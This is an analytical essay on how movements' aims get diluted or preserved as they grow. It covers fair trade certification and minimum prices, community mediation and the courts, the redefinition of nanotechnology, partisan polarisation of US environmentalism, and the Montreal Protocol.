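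Large organic farms also do some of what the movement wanted. Earthbound Farm began on two and a half acres in California and became one of the country's biggest growers of salad. In *The Omnivore's Dilemma* (2006), the journalist Michael Pollan reported the company's own estimate that its 25,000 organic acres avoided about 270,000 pounds of pesticide, or nearly 11 pounds an acre. A rule that only small local farms could meet would probably have left most of those acres under conventional farming.

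Even under the federal version of "organic", well under 1 per cent of the country's farmland was certified in 2021, though Americans bought about $71.6 billion worth of organic products in 2024.

### How large buyers entered fair trade

Fair trade began with looser standards than it later adopted. Oxfam and other charities started importing crafts from poor countries in the 1960s, and shoppers had to take the sellers' word that the trade was fair. *Social Movement Lessons from the Fair Trade Movement* (Harris, 2021) quotes the business scholar Matthew Anderson as saying that these organisations at first paid no more than the market rate and gave producers no advance payments. In 1988 Dutch activists and Mexican coffee farmers created the first certified label, Max Havelaar, so that supermarkets could sell fair trade goods. The standard usually used as the baseline for fair trade was therefore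 already designed for the mass market.

Under the fair trade model, a buyer of coffee pays the world price or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher, plus a premium that farmers' organisations spend on shared projects. Buyers were also supposed to advance up to 60 per cent of the payment before the harvest, so that farmers didn't have to borrow from moneylenders. The coffee had to come from organised small farmers, not plantations.

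From 1998, Transfair USA, later renamed Fair Trade USA, was the only body that licensed the fair trade label in the United States. It expected a firm to buy at least 5 per cent of its coffee on fair trade terms before using the seal. Activists then threatened Starbucks with a boycott unless it sold fair trade coffee. In 2000 Transfair abandoned the 5 per cent rule and let Starbucks use the seal while buying less than 1 per cent of its coffee on fair trade terms. The activists' pressure won a very large customer for fair trade coffee but also helped to weaken the standard.

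Small companies that sold only fair trade coffee complained that Starbucks was getting the same seal for almost no effort. But the fair trade share of Starbucks's coffee purchases rose to over 10 per cent by 2009. At about that time, Starbucks accounted for 16 per cent of the world's fair trade imports, according to an article by the historian Matthias Schmelzer that Harris cites. If Transfair had insisted on 5 per cent at the start, Starbucks might have met the requirement, or it might have designed its own label. The critics' case is stronger for other firms, such as J. M. Smucker, which kept its fair trade purchases below 1 per cent.

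In 2005 Nestlé obtained a Fairtrade mark in Britain for one instant coffee, Partners' Blend. Activists had been boycotting Nestlé for years over its marketing of infant formula, and the new coffee was a tiny part of its business. Critics call this "fairwashing", using a small fair trade purchase to improve a large firm's image. The label could improve Nestlé's image without being false, because it certified only the coffee.

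By 2011, nearly all the small and medium-sized American companies devoted to fair trade had dropped Transfair's certification. Their departure presumably left Transfair even more dependent on large buyers.

### Plantations and the American split

Fair Trade USA announced in September 2011 that it would leave the international system, now called Fairtrade International, at the end of the year. The Center for Global Development's *A Bit of Context on the Fair Trade Kerfuffle* (2011) traced the split to a long argument over whether fair trade was a market or a movement.

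The hardest part of the argument concerned plantations. The international system already certified tea, banana and flower plantations, but reserved coffee, cocoa, sugar and several other crops for small farmers. Fair Trade USA wanted to open every crop to plantations. Its chief executive, Paul Rice, said that plantation labourers were "the poorest of the poor" and that they got no benefit under the old rule. His point is serious, since a landless picker is usually worse off than a farmer who owns a few acres of coffee.

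Farmers' organisations replied that they already couldn't sell all they grew on fair trade terms, and in 2011 they sold only 31 per cent of their harvests that way. If a roaster could get the same seal on coffee from one big estate, it would have little reason to deal with hundreds of smallholders. The organisations agreed that plantation labour needed reform but thought a system designed for small farmers was the wrong way to achieve it.

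Critics also doubted that the labour rules would protect workers. James Daria and Anna Canning's *Certified Exploitation* concludes that Fair Trade USA's label fails to protect farmworkers in Mexico's produce industry.

Another dispute was over how much of a mixed product, such as a chocolate bar, had to be fair trade. In a statement published by Common Dreams (2011), critics objected that Fair Trade USA would put a seal on products with as little as 10 per cent fair trade content. Fair Trade USA's 2013 policy set the minimum at 20 per cent, the same as in the international system.

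### Competing labels

Opponents of Fair Trade USA could offer rival labels because nobody in the United States controlled the term "fair trade" the way the government controls "organic". In *Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, Jaffee and Howard (2016) compared the rules of the four labels then in use.

| | Plantation crops | Minimum price | Minimum share of a firm's purchases | Fair trade content needed for a seal on mixed products |
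|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair Trade USA** | Any | International level | None | 20% |
| **Fairtrade America** | Some, but not coffee or cocoa | International level | None | 20% |
| **Fair for Life** | Any | None, but must cover costs | Yes | 80% |
| **Small Producer Symbol** | None | Above international level | 5%, rising to 25% | 50% |

The international system introduced its own label, Fairtrade America, in 2012 to replace the one it had lost. The Small Producer Symbol belongs to an association of Latin American and Caribbean farmers' organisations. The symbol's rising purchase threshold addresses the problem that Starbucks posed, because it lets a large firm start small but requires it to keep buying more.

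In American fair trade, large firms weakened the original standard from within while one body had a monopoly, and the later competitors were stricter in many respects. This surprised Jaffee and Howard because with labels for timber, tuna and green buildings, a strict standard had come first and industry had then set up weaker competitors.

They weren't stricter in every respect, though. Fair for Life certifies plantations for any crop, and a labour rights group accused it of continuing to certify a chocolate company that had interfered with a union drive. Jaffee and Howard also counted how often each label's documents mention the principles of the World Fair Trade Organization. Passages about paying a fair price made up 16.2 per cent of those they coded for the Small Producer Symbol and 1.8 per cent for Fair Trade USA. These shares measure emphasis more than strictness, because a standard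 can set a high price in one sentence.

The stricter labels had trouble growing. When Jaffee and Howard wrote, the Small Producer Symbol had 60 producer groups and nine licensed buyers, while Fair Trade USA had Starbucks, Dole and Hershey. They concluded that, among the four labels, the stricter ones were generally smaller. Shoppers are unlikely to correct this by themselves, since most people in a survey that Jaffee and Howard cite couldn't tell a full fair trade seal from the version that covers a single ingredient.

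### The minimum price

A standard can weaken even if nobody edits it. The original fair trade minimum price for coffee was $1.26 a pound, with no adjustment for inflation. Jaffee and Howard calculated that by 2014 the minimum would have had to reach $2.70 to be worth as much to farmers as in 1988, but it was only $1.40. A large buyer could therefore make the standard cheaper to meet just by blocking increases in the minimum price.

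Fairtrade International raised its minimum price for coffee to $1.80 in 2023. Fair Trade USA kept its own at $1.40 after consulting more than 500 buyers and nearly 400 producer organisations. According to Fair Trade USA's *Fair Trade Coffee Innovation*, over 60 per cent of the responding buyers advised against an increase, and most of the companies warned that it would reduce demand. Many producers supported the increase in principle but worried about losing sales.

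Firms did not need a committee seat to have this influence, because buyers can credibly threaten to leave a voluntary label for another one. The certifier also collects fees from the companies it licenses, so their departure would reduce its income as well as the farmers'.

In July 2026 Fairtrade International announced another increase in its minimum coffee price, to $2.00 from 1 December. Fair Trade USA at first replied that producers' earnings depended mostly on the volume of coffee sold, not the minimum price. In October it decided to match the new minimum for contracts signed from February 2027. This will close the gap that opened between the two minimums in 2023, although Brown (2026), in *Fair Trade USA Raising Minimum Coffee Prices to New Fairtrade Levels*, notes that Fair Trade USA's extra payment for organic coffee will remain 10 cents lower than Fairtrade International's.

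This looks like a strict label leading a weaker one to raise its standards, as Jaffee and Howard had hoped. But the increase cost buyers nothing at the time. Brown (2026), in *Fairtrade International Raises Price Minimums Again*, reports that the market price hadn't fallen below $2.00 since March 2024. The new minimum will affect what buyers pay only when the market price falls below it, and they will then have the same reasons to complain as in 2023. The new minimum is also still well below $2.70, even before adjusting for any inflation since 2014.

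Fairtrade's premium for conventional cane sugar went even longer without adjustment. In November 2026 Fairtrade raised it from $60 to $75 a tonne. 3BL Media's *25 Percent Premium Increase Sweetens the Deal for Cane Sugar Farmers* describes this as the first increase since the 1990s.

### Reach against strictness

Fair Trade USA's refusal in 2023 is a good case for asking whether a weaker rule that covers more coffee helps farmers more. In 2022, American companies bought 210 million pounds of coffee under its label. Suppose the market price is $1.50 a pound, roughly the price for part of autumn 2023, and all this coffee is ordinary washed arabica.

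| | $1.40 minimum | $1.80 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid, with 20-cent premium | $1.70 | $2.00 |
| Gain over the market price | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Sales needed for a total gain of $42 million | 210 million lb | 84 million lb |

Under the stricter rule, sales of labelled coffee could fall by 60 per cent before farmers as a group were worse off, because coffee that loses the label still sells at the market price. If the market price were $1.70, farmers would get 30 cents above it under the stricter rule instead of 20, and a one-third fall in sales would cancel the benefit. Above $1.80, farmers would get the same price under either rule.

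Buyers had warned that sales would fall significantly, and some might have left for good, in which case farmers would also have lost their premiums in years of high prices. But an increase of about 30 cents per pound of raw coffee seems unlikely to have cut sales by 60 per cent. The freeze was easier to justify if one expected prices to rise, as they soon did, because a higher minimum would then have brought little benefit to offset any lost customers.

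Weak rules look less favourable if they take customers from strict ones. In a hypothetical case, a weak label sells 40 million pounds and gains farmers 10 cents a pound, or $4 million, while a strict label sells 2 million pounds and gains them 60 cents a pound, or $1.2 million. If the strict label would have sold 10 million pounds without competition from the cheaper one, it would have gained farmers $6 million, more than the $5.2 million they get from both labels. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers strict fair trade labels lose to weaker ones, but the survey about confusing seals suggests that the number could be substantial.

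These totals also rest on the assumption that the gains reach farmers, and the research on that is mixed. Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn studied Costa Rican coffee mills from 1999 to 2014 and found that certified mills received higher prices and more revenue, especially when the world price was low enough for the minimum to apply. Farm owners benefited, but unskilled labourers didn't. This supports Rice's complaint about who was left out, though certifying the labourers' employers may not be the remedy. A team from London's School of Oriental and African Studies reported in 2014 that wage workers in Ethiopia and Uganda generally earned less in areas with Fairtrade-certified producers than in comparable areas without them. Fairtrade disputed the comparison.

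Alain de Janvry, Craig McIntosh and Elisabeth Sadoulet found a different problem among Central American cooperatives. Farmers pay to certify all their coffee but receive the fair trade price only on the part they can sell under the label. If certification costs 3 cents a pound and the label adds 20 cents, a cooperative that sells 15 per cent of its crop on fair trade terms gains nothing. They found that the average net benefit over time was close to zero, because the prospect of better prices attracted more producers than the market could absorb. Fair Trade USA is therefore right that volume matters, but extra volume may also attract more producers, leaving each cooperative no better off.

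The organisation's own research on 815 farmers in Peru and Colombia between 2016 and 2025 found that farmers benefit from market access and stronger organisations as well as from price. This is plausible, but the organisation had an interest in that finding because it had spent three years defending a low minimum price.

Fairtrade premiums are small relative to sales in the United States. Comunicaffe's *Fairtrade businesses lead sustainability push into 2026, says Fairtrade America* (2026) puts American sales of Fairtrade products at over $1 billion in the year to March 2025, and the premium from American brands in 2024 at about $9 million. That is less than one cent for every dollar shoppers spent, although it excludes whatever farmers gained from minimum prices. According to Brown's *Inside the 2026 Coffee Barometer, Part 1* (2026), the Barometer, a regular review of the coffee trade, argues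 that record coffee prices exposed farmers' income problems without solving them.

Fairtrade International is rewriting its standards, and plans to publish them in 2027 and begin certifying against them by 2028, according to Daily Coffee News' *fairtrade plans major standards overhaul for coffee and other crops* (2025). The organisation describes the revision as a simplification that removes no topics. Separately, Fairtrade (2026) has proposed a voluntary standard that companies could adopt on top of the ordinary one, with commitments on purchasing and extra payments towards farmers' incomes. This would keep large buyers in the system while giving stricter ones a way to distinguish themselves. American organic certifiers can't offer that distinction through their own seals. But companies can ignore the new standard, and most shoppers already struggle to tell seals apart.

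## How institutions, funders and political parties take control of a movement's agenda

Coffee buyers had a say in Fair Trade USA's minimum price because the organization depended on them for sales and fees. Movements also depend on outsiders for money, votes and people to serve, and whoever supplies these can influence what the movement tries to do. Agenda displacement occurs when the aims of allies, funders or new members replace a movement's original aim.

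A supplier has most influence over a group when it provides a large share of what the group needs and nobody else could replace it. Suppose an advice centre gets 70 per cent of its income from the city, and other donors could replace only 10 of those 70 percentage points. If the centre refuses the city's conditions, it loses 60 per cent of its income. A centre with seven equal donors would lose about 14 per cent by refusing any one donor's conditions.

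A funder may be able to change a movement's aims without threatening anyone or changing any centre's aims, by helping the centres it prefers to multiply. For example, ten of a movement's 20 centres might already work the way a funder prefers. If the funder's money lets the number of these centres grow by 20 per cent a year while the other ten stay as they are, the movement will have about 72 centres after ten years, and 62 of them will work the way the funder prefers.

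### Community mediation and the courts

In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides of a dispute reach their own agreement. *Community Mediation Programs* (McGillis, 1997), a report for the US Justice Department, describes a case from San Francisco in which a man had broken his neighbour's arm with a board. A court would have tried the assault. Instead, five volunteers heard both families one evening in a daycare centre and learned that the quarrel was really about cars blocking a driveway. The man offered to paint the kerb to show where his family's cars had to stop.

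*A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) describes how the community mediation movement arose in the late 1970s as an alternative to slow and expensive courts, and how its advocates also valued social justice, volunteering and local control over how people resolve conflicts. Ray Shonholtz, who founded the San Francisco programme, thought that its volunteers could become local leaders and take on problems such as racial tension and poor city services. Under this version of the idea, communities would not leave disputes to professionals or wait until someone had called the police.

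Coy and Hedeen divide what happened next into four stages. In the first, a movement challenges an institution that has its own reasons to respond. American courts had long backlogs and disliked minor criminal cases between neighbours or relatives, because judges could rarely tell who was lying and a fine could make the quarrel worse. A federal law enforcement agency gave many mediation programmes their first funding, and in 1978 the Justice Department set up experimental centres in Atlanta, Kansas City and Los Angeles. At this stage, the movement gave up little more than some of its independence from the system it was criticising.

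In the next stage, appropriation, the institution takes up the movement's language and techniques. Courts and prosecutors ran programmes with their own staff, though the mediators were usually volunteers. According to McGillis, the typical aims of these programmes included reducing caseloads, cutting costs and making citizens more satisfied with the justice system. Neighbourhood programmes often also aimed to decentralise decisions and develop local leaders. Both kinds offered "mediation", so the movement could no longer decide what the word meant. Taking part also became less voluntary. Court-run programmes wrote to people on official letterhead, and some letters suggested that the other party to the dispute might face charges unless both sides attended.

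Assimilation follows, in which the institution absorbs the movement's people and programmes. Independent mediation centres struggled to find cases because few people had heard of the centres, and the courts gave them a steady flow. By 2004 the vast majority of the cases that community centres mediated came from courts, according to a survey revisited in *State of Knowledge* (Charkoudian and Bilick, 2015). In return, the centres largely gave up early intervention. Their national association commits them to offering help at the earliest stage of a conflict, but a dispute that arrives from a court has already escalated.

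By the last stage, the programmes' goals had changed, outside rules shaped their work, and activists had to decide how to respond. The courts now supplied lasting funds and official standing. Hedeen used "form follows funding" to describe the concern that centres with more court money adopt the courts' values and give less weight to people's control over their own disputes. Mediators also argued over whether to require formal qualifications for volunteers, which would reassure judges but exclude some of the neighbours the movement had wanted to put in charge.

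Many mediators dislike the result. Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger argued in *The Promise of Mediation* (1994) that the field had come to focus on settling cases and neglected mediation's power to make people more capable and more understanding of each other. Bush later wrote that courts' use of mediation had grown steadily for decades while scholars criticised how the courts used it.

Whether this was co-optation depends on which early programme is used for comparison. McGillis begins the field's history in 1969 with a Philadelphia programme that the municipal court and the district attorney helped to create, and a prosecutor's office in Columbus, Ohio, started another at about the same time. The San Francisco programme came later. Mediation has kept the Philadelphia programme's purpose of dealing better with cases that courts handled badly, but has lost most of the political content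 of the San Francisco programme. *Ideological Production* (1988), a study in the *Law & Society Review*, described the making of community mediation as "a subtle transformation of language, personnel, and procedure".

The courts did not get everything they wanted either. McGillis found that most programmes had no significant effect on court caseloads or costs. Disputants benefited most. They were typically more satisfied with mediation than with court and, in small claims cases, much more likely to comply with the outcome. By 2004, nobody had measured whether community mediation made neighbourhoods more self-sufficient. Critics can therefore show that the centres moved away from that goal, but not how much they would have achieved by sticking to it.

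*The Cooptation of Gender Concepts in EU Policies* (Stratigaki, 2004) traces the phrase "reconciliation of work and family life" in the European Union's policy on equality between women and men. The phrase's early supporters wanted men and women to share housework and childcare. In the 1990s it became part of the EU's employment strategy, which gave it far more political weight. But employment officials mainly wanted more people in work, and Stratigaki argues that the phrase came to mean encouraging flexible jobs that women could combine with caring for a family. A woman who takes a part-time job and still does all the housework has reconciled work and family in the later sense but not in the earlier one. The policy may still have helped her, because many women wanted paid work but had been unable to find suitable hours.

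### Nanotechnology and the research budget

The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He meant machines the size of large molecules, called assemblers, that would build objects by moving reactive molecules into place. He thought they could make almost anything the laws of chemistry allow, including copies of themselves. They might produce goods very cheaply and repair damaged cells. But he warned that self-copying machines could escape and consume the living world, a disaster he called "gray goo".

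The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" before Drexler did, applying it to extremely precise machining in 1974. But Drexler's version attracted the public, and in 1992 he explained it to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore.

In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme to coordinate and expand federal research. Spending rose from about $270 million in 2000 to $464 million in 2001, and reached about $1.2 billion in 2005. In December 2003 President Bush signed a law authorising nearly $3.7 billion over four years. Total spending since 2001 has passed $40 billion.

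The Initiative defined nanotechnology by size, as work on matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), where materials often behave in unusual ways. Many chemists, materials scientists and chip designers already worked at that scale, and they now had good reason to call their work nanotechnology. By the before-and-after test, the word lost most of its content. Manufacturers soon sold stain-resistant trousers and sunscreen containing very small particles as nanotechnology, though Drexler's definition excluded both. The government still drew on some of the older excitement, as in the title of its 1999 brochure for the public, *Shaping the World Atom by Atom*.

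The newcomers outnumbered Drexler's supporters and also had a reason to disown them. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a widely read essay in *Wired* that drew on Drexler's warning and proposed giving up some lines of research. People asking Congress to fund research on carbon nanotubes would have preferred that voters not associate their work with the end of life on Earth.

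Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and was a leading advocate of the Initiative, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once, but its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms and would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, since an atom would often bond to the finger and not come off.

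Drexler replied in an open letter, and in December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between them. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would position whole reactive molecules, which would then react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed out that every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins according to instructions. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked how it would work without water, and how a machine that needed water could make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that assemblers would use neither enzymes nor water and would resemble a tiny factory, with conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley thought this avoided the problem, because pushing two molecules together seldom produces the reaction one wants. He ended by telling Drexler that "you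 and people around you have scared our children."

Neither man settled the question. Smalley's argument about fingers poorly described what Drexler had proposed, and Drexler couldn't point to a working device or a tested set of reactions that would build one. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reported that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems, and recommended research that could lead to experimental demonstrations. In 2013 chemists at Manchester described a synthetic molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, though it made only very short chains and worked far more slowly than a ribosome.

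Scientific doubt explains part of what happened to Drexler's idea. *Scientific American* published a very sceptical article about him in 1996, four years before Clinton's announcement, when chemists did not yet have a large programme to protect. Many chemists would probably have avoided assemblers even if Joy had never written his essay. A funding agency isn't co-opting an idea when it turns down a proposal because its reviewers think it won't work.

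Doubt doesn't explain why sceptics kept the word "nanotechnology". They could have left it to Drexler and called their field "nanoscale materials", but his word had caught the public's imagination. Doubt also doesn't fully explain how the 2003 law changed in Congress. An early House version called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final law called instead for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. Chemists already knew that this worked, at least for simple structures. A study of Drexler's proposal would have cost very little compared with $3.7 billion and might have vindicated Smalley.

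Technical difficulty is probably the main reason nobody has built an assembler, though it's hard to be sure when so little of the money went towards trying. The funding better explains why most people who say "nanotechnology" now mean something else. Drexler eventually used other terms, including "molecular manufacturing" and "atomically precise manufacturing".

### Environmentalism and the Democratic Party

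Research agencies changed what nanotechnology meant. By contrast, the American environmental movement's alliance with a political party left the movement's demands much the same but led Republicans to stop supporting them.

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote the way it wants. Dykstra points out in *Keeping score on the environment* that in 1980 Newt Gingrich, later the Republican Speaker of the House, scored 50 and Al Gore scored 35. The parties' scores in the House then moved apart.

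| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1980** | 54% | 37% | 17 points |
| **2000** | 77% | 17% | 60 points |
| **2019** | 95% | 13% | 82 points |

Voters took longer to divide. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, the gap between the parties narrowed during the 1980s, and in 1990 more than 70 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans said the country spent too little on the environment. Republican support then fell steeply over two decades, while Democratic support stayed roughly constant. In a Pew poll of March 2026, 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans wanted more American climate policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

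*A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, written by Jeffrey Heninger for the research group AI Impacts, attributes the partisan split over environmentalism more to particular people's choices than to ideology. Ronald Reagan wanted smaller government, but he praised the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. Margaret Thatcher, another conservative, called for international action on climate change in 1989.

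According to Heninger, the trouble began when environmentalists and climate scientists allied with Gore and other Democrats without seriously looking for a rising Republican to work with as well. Gore had studied under one of the first scientists to investigate global warming, and he led hearings in Congress against Reagan's cuts to climate research. In 1992, groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics, such as the Sierra Club, endorsed Bill Clinton and Gore.

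The new administration then proposed an energy tax that exempted solar and wind power but applied to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which produce hardly any carbon dioxide. To win votes, the administration exempted particular industries, which encouraged others to ask for the same. The exemptions weakened the bill without making it more popular. Congress passed a much smaller petrol tax instead, and in 1994 the Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. They had other popular causes, including opposition to gun control, but some Democrats lost votes because they had backed the energy tax.

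In 1989, fossil fuel and manufacturing firms founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and donations to politicians. Conservative think tanks accepted industry money and published work by scientists who doubted that the climate was changing dangerously. At first, only one think tank did so regularly, and Heninger thinks environmentalists might still have won over some of the others in the early 1990s.

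The 1997 dispute over the Kyoto Protocol spread the partisan split to the public. The Senate had voted unanimously against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. Gore flew to Japan to rescue the negotiations, which produced such a treaty. Clinton signed it but never submitted it to the Senate. Surveys before and after the administration's publicity campaign found no change in overall support for action, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

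Heninger also blames mission creep, in which a group gradually takes on goals beyond its original one. He observes in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that environmental organisations now promote liberal positions on many unrelated issues and reliably endorse one party. A hunter who wants clean rivers but opposes abortion may then feel he doesn't belong. This is a mild form of agenda displacement, because the organisations keep their environmental aims while adding new ones.

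*A review of why did environmentalism become partisan*, posted on LessWrong, questioned how much of this the movement could have prevented. It found little evidence that environmentalists ignored Republicans who would have listened, and noted that Heninger's own report left open whether mission creep came early enough to matter. It suggested that the split was inevitable because environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were both powerful enough to gain the support of a major party. They came into conflict in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits.

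Heninger's best evidence that a partisan divide was not inevitable comes from other countries. A 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich economies asked people whether they would change how they lived to limit climate change. The left and the right did not differ significantly in seven of them, including France and South Korea, which are otherwise very partisan. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. But six of the seven import nearly all their oil and gas, so they have no large domestic industry for a party to defend, while Canada and Australia, both big producers, had a gap. The seventh is Britain, which has North Sea oil, and agreement there has since weakened, with the Conservative Party promising in 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act. This pattern fits the reviewer's explanation at least as well as Heninger's.

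The timing is also disputed. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) found that party affiliation had predicted environmental votes in Congress increasingly well since the late 1970s, with no sudden break in the 1990s. Karol sees Reagan as the key figure in dividing the parties, because Reagan sided with westerners who wanted to develop more federal land. Politicians therefore began to divide while their voters were still converging in their views. A few decisions around 1992 are thus less likely to have started the process, though they may have brought the public into it.

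Karol also tested a third explanation, that the parties changed because they came to represent different places. Southerners made up 16 per cent of Republicans in Congress in 1971–72 and 45 per cent in 2015–16. The share of workers in energy and mining rose from 0.27 to 0.74 per cent in Republican members' constituencies and fell from 0.40 to 0.24 per cent in Democratic ones. To separate party from place, Karol compared senators from different parties who represented the same state. Their scores differed by about as much as those of Democratic and Republican senators in general, so geography can explain only a small part of the gap between the parties.

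The movement's core idea stayed the same throughout. At the United Nations, "sustainable development" came to include economic growth, but American environmentalists kept asking for binding limits on pollution, and their opponents usually rejected those limits openly instead of redefining them. *Americans’ View Of Environment Hits New Low Ahead Of Earth Day* (Rego, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which had allowed it to regulate emissions from new vehicles. The agency rejected the finding outright, when it could have diluted it by keeping it and setting very weak limits.

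In March 2026, 63 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the government was doing too little to protect the environment. But treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and most major environmental laws date from the 1960s to the 1980s, when both parties supported them. Since then, much policy has depended on who is president. Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol and George W. Bush abandoned it. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined it, and Trump left again.

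### When dependence is worth accepting

Mediators needed cases from the courts, Drexler's supporters needed research money from the government, and environmentalists needed Democratic votes in Congress. They would have struggled to get these elsewhere. The courts, the government and the people they paid also began to call their own work "mediation" or "nanotechnology", which let them change what those words meant. The Democrats mostly didn't change the environmental movement's demands, but Republican voters came to see those demands as Democratic ones.

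There is a strong case for accepting this kind of help. In 1995 mediation programmes funded by New York's court system operated in all 62 counties and served more than 100,000 people. Volunteers relying on posters and church basements would not have reached nearly as many. According to Charkoudian and Bilick, some people in the field see close ties with the courts as its greatest promise. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 provided about $370 billion for energy and climate programmes. It passed with no Republican votes, so an environmental movement that had insisted on support from both parties would probably have got far less.

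A patron's support may not last, however. Republicans cut back many of the 2022 law's tax credits in 2025, once they controlled Congress and the presidency. But when federal money for Kansas City's mediation programme ran out, the city took the programme over in January 1981, and by 1997 it reported having resolved more than 15,000 disputes. Depending on a patron is less risky for a movement if someone else would pay to continue the work.

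It also matters whether the new work replaces the old. Suppose a neighbourhood centre that mediates 200 disputes a year, all before anyone has gone to court, starts accepting 900 court referrals a year as well. It loses nothing if it still handles the original 200. But if the referrals take up so much volunteer time that it can handle only 100 early cases, it has exchanged 100 early cases for 900 late ones, and refusing the referrals would have been right only if an early case were worth more than nine late ones. Most evaluations of community mediation wouldn't show which had happened, because they record how many disputes ended in agreement and how satisfied the parties were.

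## What has kept ideas intact as movements grew

Campaigners against CFCs, the ozone-damaging gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, had a much easier aim to check than community mediation did. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a laboratory on a remote coast can detect whether the world has stopped releasing them.

The campaign to protect the ozone layer, the tobacco control movement and the open-source software movement all grew very large, and each kept at least part of a demanding idea. We can look at which protections these ideas had and check whether the ideas that lost their content had them too.

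### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer. American shoppers gave up many aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

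The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFCs altogether, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. They also set limits on HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to the ozone layer.

| | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| **CFCs: freeze** | 1989 | 1999 |
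| **CFCs: large cut** | 75% by 1994 | 85% by 2007 |
| **CFCs: end** | 1996 | 2010 |
| **HCFCs: end, except for servicing equipment** | 2020 | 2030 |

By the before-and-after test, this idea gained content as it spread. The Protocol is also one of the rare treaties that every country has ratified, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from WMO, the UN's weather agency. In the imaginary forest agreement, each new signatory pushed the limit up. The Protocol instead made governments better off joining a strict agreement than staying out. A fund paid for by richer countries helps poorer ones convert their factories, and members may not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty.

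For each group of chemicals, the treaty limits a country's consumption, which is the sum over all the chemicals in the group of

*d* × (*P* − *F* + *I* − *E*)

Here *d* is the damage a tonne of the substance does to ozone compared with a tonne of CFC-11, *P* is production, *I* is imports, *E* is exports and *F* is the amount factories use as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 for refrigerators, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70. A minister can't offset that number against jobs, which the three pillars of sustainability would permit.

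Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol. In 2016 they extended the treaty to HFCs, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

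Atmospheric measurements confirm much of this. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

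The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working, because people can pick a year that makes it look like a success or a failure. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributed its size in 2026 to unusual weather, and quoted a scientist's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their peak level.

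Measurements have also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than it would have if production had stopped. Others traced much of the excess to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* suggest that the damage was still very small when monitoring detected the problem. If the gas had gone into insulating foam, which releases it slowly, and producers had taken ten years to stop, recovery would have been delayed by about two years.

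The weakest part of the treaty is the *F* in the formula, feedstock, which negotiators left unrestricted because an expert panel estimated that well-run plants leaked only 0.5 per cent of it and expected its use to shrink. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical loss at 3.6 per cent and finds that reported use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. By these figures, leakage is now about 19 times what it would have been at the panel's rate and the volumes of 2000. If this leakage continues, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066.

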